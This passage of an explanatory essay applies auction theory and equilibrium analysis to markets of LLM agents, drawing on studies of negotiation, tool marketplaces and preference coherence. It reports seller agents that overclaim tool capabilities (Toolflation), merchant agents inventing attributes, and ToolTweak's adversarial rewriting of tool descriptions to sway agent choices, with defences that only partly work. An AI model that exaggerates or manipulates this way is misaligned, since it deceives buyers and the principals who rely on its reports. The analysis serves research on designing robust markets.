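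The formula includes only the sum of the regrets. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) also points out that these bounds need the players' average regret to be small, not every player's. One badly tuned agent among a thousand therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly, although it can keep play as a whole from approaching a coarse correlated equilibrium.

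Like the truthfulness proofs for auctions, the argument requires each agent to have a fixed cost function, because it compares the agent's actual cost with what its cost would have been under a different action.

*The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) shows that smoothness bounds hold at full strength when players have private preferences, provided that these preferences are independent of one another. The bounds do not extend in general to correlated preferences, which agents may well have if they run on the same model or read the same search results.

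Smoothness also applies when agents buy several tools in separate auctions. When players maximize payoffs instead of minimizing costs, it guarantees a fraction λ/(1 + μ) of the best possible welfare. Roughgarden puts a theorem by Christodoulou and colleagues on simultaneous second-price auctions in this form. With λ = μ = 1, the bidders obtain at least half of the best total value. The theorem requires that no agent bids more for a set of tools than the set is worth to it, and that each additional tool is worth less the more tools an agent already has. The crop forecast in the section on auctions breaks the second condition, because the imagery was worth nothing without the analysis.

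### A routing system with a claimed bound

In *Game-Theoretic Multi-LLM Routing for Safer Agents in the Wild* (ICML 2026), Wang, Shen and colleagues claim a constant price-of-anarchy bound for a population of language models. Their framework, SRLA, sends queries to several models and combines the answers. It treats the models as points in a network and defines each model's "latency" as a combination of its prediction error and its congestion.

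The S in SRLA stands for Stackelberg. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move and the others respond. The two-tool example shows why a leader helps. Suppose a router controls a quarter of the agents and sends them all to the fixed tool. The other three quarters choose the shared tool and wait 0.75 seconds. The average wait is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.81 seconds, which is only 8% above the best possible average, compared with 33% without the router. A router that controlled half the agents could reach the optimum.

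SRLA's bound applies to a layout of parallel paths that the leader has fixed. The paper also claims that the weights on the models' answers, which the system adjusts a little after each error, converge to a type of correlated equilibrium. Both results combine errors and delays into one number, so someone has to decide how many seconds of delay equal one wrong answer. The abstract gives no constant for the bound and reports no experiment. The bound would guarantee that the system is nearly as good as central planning if the constant were 1.1, but would guarantee very little if it were 20.

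Wang and colleagues also argue that the bound caps the worst-case influence of any single agent, so that a compromised one can't dominate the system's decisions. A price-of-anarchy bound does not imply this by itself, because it describes agents that reduce their own costs, and an attacker may accept a high cost to slow down or mislead everyone else. The smoothness proof would fail for such an agent at the step where its cost is taken to be no higher than it would be under the plan. SRLA's other safeguard is more relevant. It weights answers by leverage scores, a statistical measure of how far one data point can sway a result, which according to the abstract helps to stop an overconfident model from dominating.

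*Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (2025) studies a related model with a clearer link to data. Model providers are the leaders and set prices, and customers are the followers and choose a service. The paper proves that the customers' choices have exactly one equilibrium at any given prices, estimates their preferences from real routing data, and reports that the fitted model explains about 90% of the variation in traffic. This is evidence that an equilibrium model can describe real demand for language models. But the providers set prices to maximize their own profit, so the result does not show how close the traffic comes to the lowest total cost.

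### When more information means fewer trades

Markets lose welfare when a buyer and a seller who could both gain fail to make a deal. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including several from the autumn of 2026, and found that agents often did worse when everyone knew everyone's valuations. One might expect the opposite, because private information makes some failed deals unavoidable, by the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem.

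One setting was a double auction. Three buyers with private valuations and three sellers with private costs each wanted to trade one unit, and all six ran on the same model. The buyers each submitted one bid and the sellers each submitted one asking price, all at the same time and without revisions. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

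The researchers ran 30 such markets under different disclosure rules. Under coarse disclosure, agents learned how buyers ranked by valuation and sellers by cost. Under full disclosure, they learned every exact valuation and cost. The table shows the share of possible gains that agents realized, for five of the models.

| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
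| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The agents lost these gains by asking for too much, not by pairing up badly. For Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the pairs that the auction formed could have produced over 99% of the maximum under either rule. With full disclosure, sellers on every model raised their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers on every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their valuations. The number of trades fell for nine of the ten models in markets with wide margins, where each missed deal means the largest loss.

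Suppose a buyer values an item at 90 cents and the seller's cost is 40. If each knows the other's figure, the seller may ask for 80 and the buyer may offer 50, so they miss a deal worth 50 cents. Any price between 40 and 90 is a Nash equilibrium if both name it, but so is an asking price of 95 with a bid of 35, because neither side can profit by meeting the other's price. Full information thus turns the auction into a coordination problem, like the choice between two storage tools, and its worst equilibrium produces no gains from trade.

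Full disclosure also lowered the gains in double auctions when Erdogan and colleagues paired different models. They paired four of the models with one another, and the gains fell in all six combinations, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

In a second setting, where two agents bartered, disclosing more about their preferences had mixed effects. Each agent held goods that the other wanted more, and they had up to eight messages to agree on an exchange. Under coarse disclosure, each agent learned which good the other preferred, and under full disclosure it learned the exact values. Moving from coarse to full disclosure lowered the realized gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol, but raised them from 68.9% to 79.0% for GPT-6 Luna and from 72.1% to 85.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

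In one market, two Sonnet 5 agents with coarse information swapped two units for two and reached the maximum total gain. With full information, one of them gave only one unit for two, which increased its own gain but reduced the total to 75% of the maximum. Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer *extractive* if it benefits the agent making it but lowers both the other agent's gain and the total. In markets that gave the second agent more room for such counteroffers, GPT-6 Sol's extractive counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation under full disclosure. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum, while the first agent's fell by 22.5.

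So models that already found good exchanges with coarse information mostly used the extra detail to claim a larger share, while weaker negotiators used it to find better exchanges. Good exchanges are much harder to find with ten kinds of goods instead of two, and in that setting full disclosure helped nine of the ten models, raising GPT-5.1 from 63.8% to 80.4%. The outcome was close to optimal when a mediator used the exact values to propose the exchange with the highest total gain and the agents could only accept or refuse. An operator could therefore collect valuations without showing them to the other side, as a VCG auction does, but the agents would then need a reason to report them honestly.

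The third setting, haggling over the price of a single item, shows how much depends on the measure. Grok 4.7 reached agreement in 80% of six-message negotiations with coarse disclosure and in all of them with full disclosure. If welfare is the sum of the two sides' gains, this is an improvement, because the price only divides a fixed amount between them. But Erdogan and colleagues scored the setting by the normalized Nash product,

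*W* = 4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)²,

where *v* is the buyer's valuation, *c* the seller's cost and *p* the price. An even split scores 1, a 95–5 split scores 0.19, and a failed negotiation scores 0. On this measure Grok 4.7 fell from 0.71 to 0.17. A Grok seller that made the first offer took 98.7% of the gain on average, and one that responded took 17.4%.

All these markets had known payoffs, and the researchers chose them for particular features, so the percentages don't estimate what real markets lose. The confidence intervals cover differences between markets but not differences between repeated runs of the same market. The drops for Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 are too large for that omission to matter much, but the 1.6-point drop for Sonnet 5 could easily be noise.

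### Markets for people's own belongings

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how agents traded real goods on behalf of Anthropic employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person had a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers and haggled in a chat channel without consulting anyone, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterwards, people brought in the goods and exchanged them.

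The company ran the market four times in parallel and told participants only at the end which run counted. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. In these mixed runs, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12.

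The price differences are transfers, since an Opus seller gains what the buyer loses and social welfare stays the same. The two extra deals could be a real gain, but they could also be deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. The four runs produced 782 deals in total. The all-Opus run that counted had 186 and the other three averaged about 199, so there is no sign that a market with weaker agents closes fewer deals overall. Most of the measured advantage of a better model therefore seems to come from getting a larger share of the gains, rather than from increasing them.

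Instructions mattered much less than the model. When people told their agents to bargain hard, their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in the interview, and the rest was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. With 69 people, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Participants barely noticed which model represented them. On a scale where 4 is fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the bundle of goods from their Opus run and 11 preferred the one from their Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

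Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel, compared agents' judgement with their principals'. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open floor. Each person also ranked ten books, and this ranking agreed with the one their agent had formed from the chat on 61% of pairs of books.

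Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right, though Anthropic considers the agent's 61% surprisingly good for such a short chat, and it may be. Ten books form 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. Suppose two agents agree to swap books because each believes its principal will prefer the other agent's book. If each belief is right 61% of the time, independently of the other, the swap makes both people better off in 37% of cases, one better off and one worse off in 48%, and both worse off in 15%.

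According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market lost welfare mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants. No auction rule could recover that loss, because an auction can only use the valuations that agents report. When the company reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model again affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. Interviewing participants for longer might help them more than changing the model or the instructions.

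### Whose payoffs count

The 64.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and the 61% in Project Swap measure different things. Erdogan and colleagues wrote the valuations into the prompts and used those same valuations to calculate the gains, so their figure shows how well the agents pursued the payoffs they were given. By design, no one else's preferences were involved. In Project Swap, the payoffs depend on what people want to read, which the agents had to guess. A market could score 100% by the agents' own valuations even if most people ended up with the wrong book.

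Project Deal includes an example of how an agent's valuation can differ from its principal's. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which was a successful purchase by the agent's valuation. Anthropic notes that the agent had modeled his tastes with uncanny accuracy, but that a person probably wouldn't have bought the same snowboard twice.

The gap can also arise when designers choose the payoffs themselves. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, trained a small Qwen model to treat a conversation as a game between itself and the user. Before answering, the model writes a table of payoffs for both sides under various combinations of questions and answers, and picks the combination with the highest joint welfare. Training rewards it for the joint welfare of the final response, which is

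*W* = √(*U* × *L*),

where *U* is the user's welfare and *L* the model's. Because the formula multiplies the two, *W* is zero if either side gets nothing.

The designers set the components of *U* and *L* before training. The user's welfare is 50% answer quality, 20% suitable length and 30% short reasoning. The model's welfare is 40% answer quality, 20% suitable length, 20% correct formatting of the reasoning and 20% payoff-table quality. No user chose these weights, and the model has no evident stake in them.

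Part of a rise in *W* can therefore come from changes that don't benefit the user. Suppose an answer gets half marks for quality and full marks for length and speed, so that *U* is 0.75. If the model gets no marks for the format of its reasoning or for its payoff table, *L* is 0.4. If it gets full marks for both with the same answer, *L* is 0.8. Joint welfare then rises by 41%, while *U* stays at 0.75.

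*GTAlign* reports a 7.2% gain in social welfare over its baselines on familiar kinds of task and 10.5% on new ones, with gains of 4.9% and 7.4% in answer quality. A language model did much of the scoring. A user study provides better evidence, because its ratings come from outside the formula and so can show whether the designers' weights roughly match what users want. People in the study rated their satisfaction 11.3% higher, and higher values of *W* went with higher human ratings.

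The payoff table also lets the provider change the model's behaviour without retraining. In one demonstration, the researchers stopped the model after it had written its table, subtracted a charge for each token from the user's payoffs, and let the model continue. It then gave a direct answer instead of asking a clarifying question. A provider that earns more from long answers could edit the table to favour them, and the model would still report that it had chosen the option with the highest social welfare.

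## Tool sellers that describe their own products

An agent usually chooses a tool before seeing it work, so it has to guess from each tool's name, description and input schema. The seller supplies all three and gains when agents choose its tool.

Sellers' descriptions often omit information that an agent needs. *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (2026) sampled 32,000 descriptions of agents from three public platforms, including the GPT Store. Almost all of them stated what the agent does, but about 90% did not specify its inputs, 75% did not specify its outputs, and 95% mentioned no limits on its use. The descriptions were written mainly for people browsing a catalogue.

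Many sellers also have close rivals. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 17,630 entries from six MCP marketplaces. More than half were invalid or of little value, such as placeholders and abandoned prototypes, which left 8,060 valid servers. The 2026 survey by Tang and colleagues found about 15 times as many, partly because it covered 17 marketplaces and filtered entries differently. It estimates that 74.1% of tools have at least 20 functional alternatives. (The 2025 study's finding that 41.9% of projects appear in more than one marketplace is about repeated listings of the same project, not about competing tools.)

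Tools with the same function can differ a great deal in quality. The most recent updates to the 18 Gmail tools in the 2026 survey were between 15 and 480 days old at the time of data collection. In 41% of comparable pairs, one tool's code was more than 2.5 times as complex as the other's. An agent that reads only names, descriptions and schemas does not see a tool's update date or code complexity.

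### Why free claims stop informing buyers

Suppose a strong tool can answer 90% of buyers' questions and a weak one can answer 10%. Each seller either describes its tool honestly or claims that it answers everything. Both tools cost the same. Buyers believe the descriptions, choose the tool that claims to answer more questions, and pick at random if the claims are equal. Each cell of the table shows how many of 100 calls the strong seller and the weak seller win, followed by the share of buyers' questions that get answered.

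| | Weak seller is honest | Weak seller exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Strong seller is honest | 100 and 0 (90% answered) | 0 and 100 (10% answered) |
| Strong seller exaggerates | 100 and 0 (90% answered) | 50 and 50 (50% answered) |

The weak seller gains by exaggerating no matter what the strong seller does. The strong seller must then exaggerate too, or it loses every call. In the only Nash equilibrium, both sellers exaggerate and buyers get answers to half their questions.

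More sceptical buyers would not improve this result. If some wording still attracted more calls from them, both sellers would use it, because each profits from a call whether or not its tool can answer the question. In equilibrium, the wording can't help buyers tell the tools apart, so buyers may as well choose at random. Economists call a message that is free to send and impossible to check *cheap talk*. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that how much information it can carry depends on how closely the two sides' interests agree.

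The strong seller may even leave the market. If an answer is worth 12 cents, an informed buyer would pay up to 10.8 cents for a call to the strong tool. A buyer that can't tell the tools apart will pay at most 6 cents for either. If a call costs the strong seller 7 cents to serve, it stops selling, and buyers are left with the weak tool, whose calls are worth 1.2 cents each. George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the example of used cars.

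### What seller agents did when told only to compete

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models that write tool descriptions behave like the sellers in the table. (This group did not write the MCP survey.) They took ten data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from Apify, an online store for such tools. For each platform they wrote 360 questions, each asking for one fact about one product or account.

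Before opening the market, the researchers ran every tool on every product or account, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. On Amazon, the best tool answered 92% of the questions, the second-best answered 83%, and four tools answered none. A buyer that chose at random would succeed 28% of the time, compared with 98% for one that always chose a suitable tool.

Each tool had its own seller agent, which wrote the tool's description and could revise it before each of 19 rounds. The seller saw the original description, the input schema and a real sample of the tool's output. It also saw its rivals' current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. Its prompt set the goal of being selected more often in the next round, with no encouragement to exaggerate and no instruction to be honest. Buyer agents running on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol then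 chose a tool for each question. They saw only the descriptions, in random order, and were told that all tools cost the same. All ten sellers in a market ran on the same model.

In all 20 markets, the sellers ended up claiming more fields (kinds of fact, such as a price or a rating) than the original descriptions did. The researchers labeled a claimed field *overclaimed* if the tool returned it for fewer than half of the products or accounts, and *unsupported* if it was missing from the sample output that the seller had seen.

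On Amazon, the average number of overclaimed fields per description rose from 0.4 to 5.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, and to between 0.9 and 1.6 with the other four models. Unsupported claims rose from 0.5 to 4.7 with Gemini but never exceeded 0.8 with the others. The other four models therefore mostly added fields they had seen in the sample. Some of their overclaiming probably came from generalizing from a single sample rather than from dishonesty, although they also kept false claims from the original descriptions.

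The new descriptions changed which tools buyers chose. The table shows how often they chose the most capable tool, averaged over the two kinds of buyer.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Amazon | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Original vendors | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

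Buyers lost little when the sellers ran on any of the first four models, because buyers who stopped choosing the best tool chose other capable tools instead. In these 16 markets, the buyers' success rate never ended more than seven points below its starting level, and in 11 of them it ended higher. Longer lists of fields helped buyers choose among the capable tools.

The Gemini sellers copied the wording of the most popular tools until the descriptions were nearly alike. In one round, six descriptions opened with the same sentence. Buyers then chose whichever tool came first in the list for 61% to 79% of questions. On Amazon, where 89% of their choices had succeeded at the start, only about 30% now did, roughly what a buyer choosing at random would achieve. The Instagram success rate dropped from 77% to 40%. Buyers even called a database of seller contacts, which could answer none of the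 questions, in rounds when its description presented it as a product scraper.

The Gemini markets match the cheap-talk prediction fairly well. Markets with the other four models fell far short of it under the same incentives, so buyers there depended on the sellers' restraint. That restraint may not last if vendors choose the model that brings them the most calls. Vendors of weak tools would have good reason to switch to Gemini, since these tools together won at most 18 of 7,200 choices in any of the other models' markets but between 867 and 1,926 in the Gemini markets.

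Instructions can reduce exaggeration. In a shorter rerun, the Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when an added sentence asked them to claim just the fields that their tools return. They exaggerated more when told that revenue depended entirely on being selected. But the vendor writes these instructions and may prefer to leave out the request for accuracy. Tang, Bai and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which merchant agents told to beat a rival invented product attributes even when told to be honest.

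The experiment was in some ways harsher on buyers than a real market. They couldn't switch to another tool after a failure, had no memory of earlier purchases, and saw neither vendor names nor usage counts. Sellers' reputations would probably have protected some of them. The researchers also studied only two groups of tools and ran most combinations of buyer, seller model and platform only once.

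### Checkable claims and costly signals

Claims become informative again if buyers can check them. Sanford Grossman argued in 1981 that sellers will then reveal their quality voluntarily. Suppose four tools answer 90%, 60%, 30% and 10% of questions, and a platform publishes a tool's measured success rate only if its seller agrees, so sellers can withhold their rates but can't misstate them.

If all four sellers, at 90%, 60%, 30% and 10%, stay silent, buyers expect the average of 47.5% from each. The sellers at 90% and 60% therefore gain by publishing their figures. Buyers then expect 20% from a silent seller, the average of 30% and 10%, so the seller at 30% publishes too. Only the seller at 10% stays silent, and buyers can infer its figure.

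This works only if buyers treat a seller's silence as a bad sign and the platform can easily measure success. Tang, Bai and colleagues suggest that platforms show, next to each tool's description, a record of the fields the tool has actually returned. A platform that runs the tools can keep such a record, but Guo, Hao and colleagues note that some MCP marketplaces, including MCP.so and Cursor Directory, mainly index tools that run elsewhere. Those marketplaces presumably have no such records.

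A claim that buyers can't check may still inform them if a seller of a bad tool would lose money by making it. Suppose a satisfied buyer returns often enough to earn the seller 50 cents in profit, while a disappointed buyer makes one call, which earns 10 cents, and leaves. A seller that spends 30 cents per new buyer on advertising then gains 20 cents if its tool is good and loses 20 cents if it is bad. Only sellers of good tools will advertise, so advertising is evidence of quality regardless of its content. Phillip Nelson made a similar argument in 1974.

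Writing a better description costs a seller agent almost nothing, so descriptions don't work as signals in this way. Li and Qiu (2026) study an intermediate case in which participants can pay to inflate a signal of how deserving they are. Their planner has to weigh assigning resources to the right participants against the participants' total welfare, because a rule that rewards strong signals also encourages participants to waste money inflating them.

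### Payment that depends on results

A buyer can also pay only for answers. Suppose it pays 8 cents per answer, and each attempt costs the seller 1 cent. The strong seller expects 0.9 × 8 − 1 = 6.2 cents per call, and the weak one expects 0.1 × 8 − 1 = −0.2 cents, so the weak seller no longer has a reason to exaggerate to get more calls. But if an attempt costs only 0.1 cents, the weak seller expects to make 0.7 cents per call and has a reason to exaggerate again.

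*Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026) designs contracts of this kind for assigning several tasks among several agents. Each agent reports its type, which determines its chance of completing a task. The mechanism then assigns the tasks, possibly at random, and pays an agent only if it completes its task, so an agent with no chance of success gains nothing by claiming otherwise.

An agent with a small chance of success might still gain from a false claim, and the mechanism can't deter this with a fine because payments can't be negative. The principal must therefore choose assignments and payments that are Bayesian incentive compatible and ensure that no agent expects to lose by taking part.

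This mechanism takes types as reports, but agents on a marketplace describe their skills in prose. Von Allmen's 2026 work addresses that case by studying how to allocate tasks using textual skill descriptions. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) lists the work among manuscripts that had been accepted for a July workshop on game theory and language models but were not yet public, so it can't yet count as evidence that such a mechanism works.

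Even an honest agent may misjudge its own abilities. *MarketBench* (2026) shows why this matters with a simple model of two agents. One is better on average but more expensive, and each also has strengths that vary by task. A market helps the principal only if the agents have information about their fit for a task that the principal lacks. Otherwise the principal could choose between them equally well without a market, or pay both to attempt the task. In the example with the strong and the weak tool, calling both would raise the success rate only from 90% to 91% if their failures are independent.

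*MarketBench* tested six recent models on 93 software engineering tasks and found that the models misjudged both their chances of success and how much text they would generate. Auctions based on these estimates assigned tasks differently from an allocation with full information. Paying by results can penalize an overconfident agent afterwards, but the principal still loses time on the failed attempt.

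If a language model reads a seller's own account of its work before deciding whether the work is good enough to pay for, the seller can influence that decision. Della Penna proposes letting the seller's text influence which seller the buyer chooses, but basing payment on evidence the seller didn't write, such as execution records, hidden tests or later audits.

Complete separation is difficult, so Della Penna calculates how much influence is tolerable. Let γ be the amount a provider expects to lose by misreporting if its text can't affect its grade, and *D* the most it can gain from swaying the buyer's decision. Let *L* be the largest difference that the grade can make to its payment, and ε the largest change in the probabilities of the possible grades that its text can cause. Honest reporting remains the best choice if

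γ > *D* + 2*L*ε.

If a pass is worth 10 cents more than a fail and the text can change the chance of a pass by 5 percentage points, the last term is 2 × 10 × 0.05 = 1 cent. Raising all payments tenfold multiplies both γ and *L* by ten, so larger rewards don't compensate for a grader that is too easy to influence. Larger rewards can outweigh *D*, but *D* may be large for a tool seller, because sellers often write descriptions solely to get their tools called.

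### When wording alone changes the choice

The remedies for false claims don't help if buyers respond to wording unrelated to quality. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation, with five similar tools for each task. A program rewrote the name and description of one tool at a time, without changing what the tool did. On average, the rewritten tool's share of choices rose from about 20% to 81.6% with DeepSeek Chat as the buyer, and to between 34% and 74% with the other five models.

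The models had strong preferences among the tools from the start. The starting figure of 20% does not show this, because the shares of five tools always average 20% if the agent chooses one of them every time. In another test, two identical tools had very different shares when their names differed only in ending with "1" or "2". The higher figures somewhat overstate the method's effect, because each is the best of several attempts. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may be less easily swayed.

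The researchers tried two defences. In the first, the buyer's model restated every description in neutral language before choosing. This lowered the rewritten tool's share from 81.6% to 48.6% for DeepSeek Chat but only from 73.6% to 63.3% for GPT-OSS 20B. When the rewriting program could practise against this defence, the share for DeepSeek Chat rose again to 59.7%.

The second defence was a filter based on *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. According to the paper's abstract, both defences reduced bias, but its detailed results show that a simple perplexity threshold doesn't work. The rewritten descriptions had slightly lower perplexity than the originals on average, and the two sets of scores overlapped almost completely.

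The program that presents tools to the agent can also influence which one it chooses, sometimes for the better. When Tang and colleagues grouped candidate tools by function instead of using a flat list, all four models they tested completed more tasks, with gains of up to 12 percentage points when there were many candidates.

Market theorems start from a *demand function* *s*(*p*, *q*), which gives the share of buyers that choose a tool at price *p* and quality *q*. But in the *ToolTweak* experiment, the same tools got very different shares depending on the wording *w* of their descriptions, so the share is *s*(*p*, *q*, *w*). A seller that can change *w* for free has less reason to lower its price or improve its tool. The routing study in the previous section estimated customers' preferences from their past choices and used them to derive prices. If the customers were agents like those in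 *ToolTweak*, these estimates could become wrong as soon as a seller rewrote its description.

The buyer's preferences may be stable, with only its beliefs changing. On this view, it still wants an accurate forecast and treats a confident description as evidence that it will get one. This fits the Amazon and Instagram markets quite well, since buyers there kept looking for a tool that could answer the question. Game theory allows beliefs to change, but it requires players to draw reasonable conclusions from the evidence. A digit at the end of a name is not evidence of quality, and a buyer that knows sellers write their own descriptions should discount their praise.

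Auctioning the call doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose an agent values a call to a forecasting tool at 90 cents after reading one description and at 65 cents after reading another, although the tool is worth the same to its principal either way. If the agent bids truthfully and a rival bids 80 cents, the wording of the description determines whether the agent or the rival gets the call.

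## When an agent's preferences depend on its prompt and on what its tools return

The guarantees for truthful bidding, equilibrium and welfare all assume that each player's utility function stays fixed, so they are useful for tool-using agents only to the extent that those agents' preferences are stable.

### What a utility function requires

A utility function summarizes choices, and an agent can have one without feeling or wanting anything. Write *x* ⪰ *y* when an agent ranks outcome *x* at least as high as outcome *y*. For a finite list of outcomes, a utility function exists if the ranking meets two conditions:

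- *Completeness*: for any two outcomes, *x* ⪰ *y* or *y* ⪰ *x*, or both if the agent is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if *x* ⪰ *y* and *y* ⪰ *z*, then *x* ⪰ *z*.

We can then assign each outcome *x* a number *u*(*x*) such that *x* ⪰ *y* exactly when *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*). No such numbers exist for an agent that prefers tool X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If the agent starts with Z and will pay a cent for each swap to a tool it prefers, a trader can sell it Y, then X, then Z again, leaving it 3 cents poorer. Economists call this a money pump.

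An auction needs more than an agent's ranking of outcomes. Expected utility can represent the agent's preferences only if its ranking of gambles meets further conditions, which von Neumann and Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. VCG also needs values in money, and ranking "slot" above "no slot" doesn't show that the slot is worth 90 cents to the agent.

The ranking must also not depend on how the outcomes are described, a condition textbooks often leave unstated. A language model has only descriptions to rank, so its ranking should be written ⪰_*c*, where *c* is the text in its context. A single utility function can represent the model's preferences only if the ranking is the same for any two texts that describe the same options.

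A language model's preferences may not even be complete. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures completeness as the probability that the model's answer is one of the options on the menu, and treats the axioms as restrictions to test because the architecture doesn't guarantee them. Models also produce probabilities for the next word rather than values for outcomes, as Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*. Suppose an advertiser's model would choose between two words with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and an auction that blends several advertisers' models can produce either 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.8 and 0.2. The even split is closer to the model's own probabilities, but the uneven one gives more weight to its favourite word. The model's output doesn't determine which it prefers, so Dütting and colleagues assume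 only a partial ranking.

### Evidence for coherent preferences

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen et al., 2023) looked for contradictions in GPT's choices, such as picking bundle A when B was affordable and, on another occasion, picking B when A was affordable. According to *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), the choices often passed standard consistency tests in allocation problems.

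In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 510 in 30 categories. The choices were largely transitive and fitted a utility function, and they became more coherent as models grew larger and more capable.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models in four domains, including political policies and lives saved in different countries. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and domain.

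*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found that more capable ones had fewer intransitive cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 on choices based on Quora material. But a bias towards the first or second option presented also tends to produce cycles. Among models without a strong bias of this kind, the correlation was −0.60 on the Quora material and −0.25 on GDPval, a set of professional tasks, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

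Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make future systems more coherent, since an agent vulnerable to a money pump would lose money in a market. That seems plausible for contradictions that cost the principal a noticeable sum, but the pressure is much weaker when an agent picks a slightly worse hotel because of the order in which it read the reviews.

### Evidence against them

A utility function can fit choices from a fixed list and still fail on small variations of the same items. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They kept 100 of these "ladders" after checking that the order was clear. Each model then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A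 to B, so the win rate against a given statement should never fall as the version gets better.

It never fell in 59.5% of cases, on average over 16 model configurations. The table shows this percentage for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
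| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made five of the six models more coherent, but size did not reliably help. GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the full GPT-5.4 in both columns. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. Some of them therefore preferred A to B and an improved A to A, but B to the improved A.

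The test is strict, because one small dip in the win rate across the seven versions counts as a failure. The win rates mostly rose, and a curve that never falls fitted them closely. So these models have a rough order of preference with local contradictions. Such a contradiction can change the winner of an auction when bidders have similar valuations.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found that the order of two options had a larger effect. Five models, including GPT-5.2, read pairs of short stories and chose the one that was morally worse. Each story described a violation of one of seven principles, such as loyalty or fairness. The researchers used stories at six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

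| Condition | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| For every pair, at least half the choices fit one ranking | 36 of 60 |
| For every pair, at least 90% of the choices fit one ranking | 8 of 60 |
| The choices fit a random mixture of several rankings | 13 of 60 |

The 36 sets are far more than chance would produce. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and if a coin toss decided each pair, only about one set in 416 (7!/2²¹) would fit a single ranking. But reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second-mildest in the other. Each order may therefore have its own utility function, which would not satisfy a theorem that assumes one function for both orders.

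Averaging can hide how much a model's preferences depend on its prompt. Suppose a model chooses X over Y 90% of the time when X is listed first, but only 20% of the time when Y is listed first. The average, 55%, looks like a mild, stable preference for X, even though the model usually picks whichever option comes first. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same moral ranking, yet the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets.

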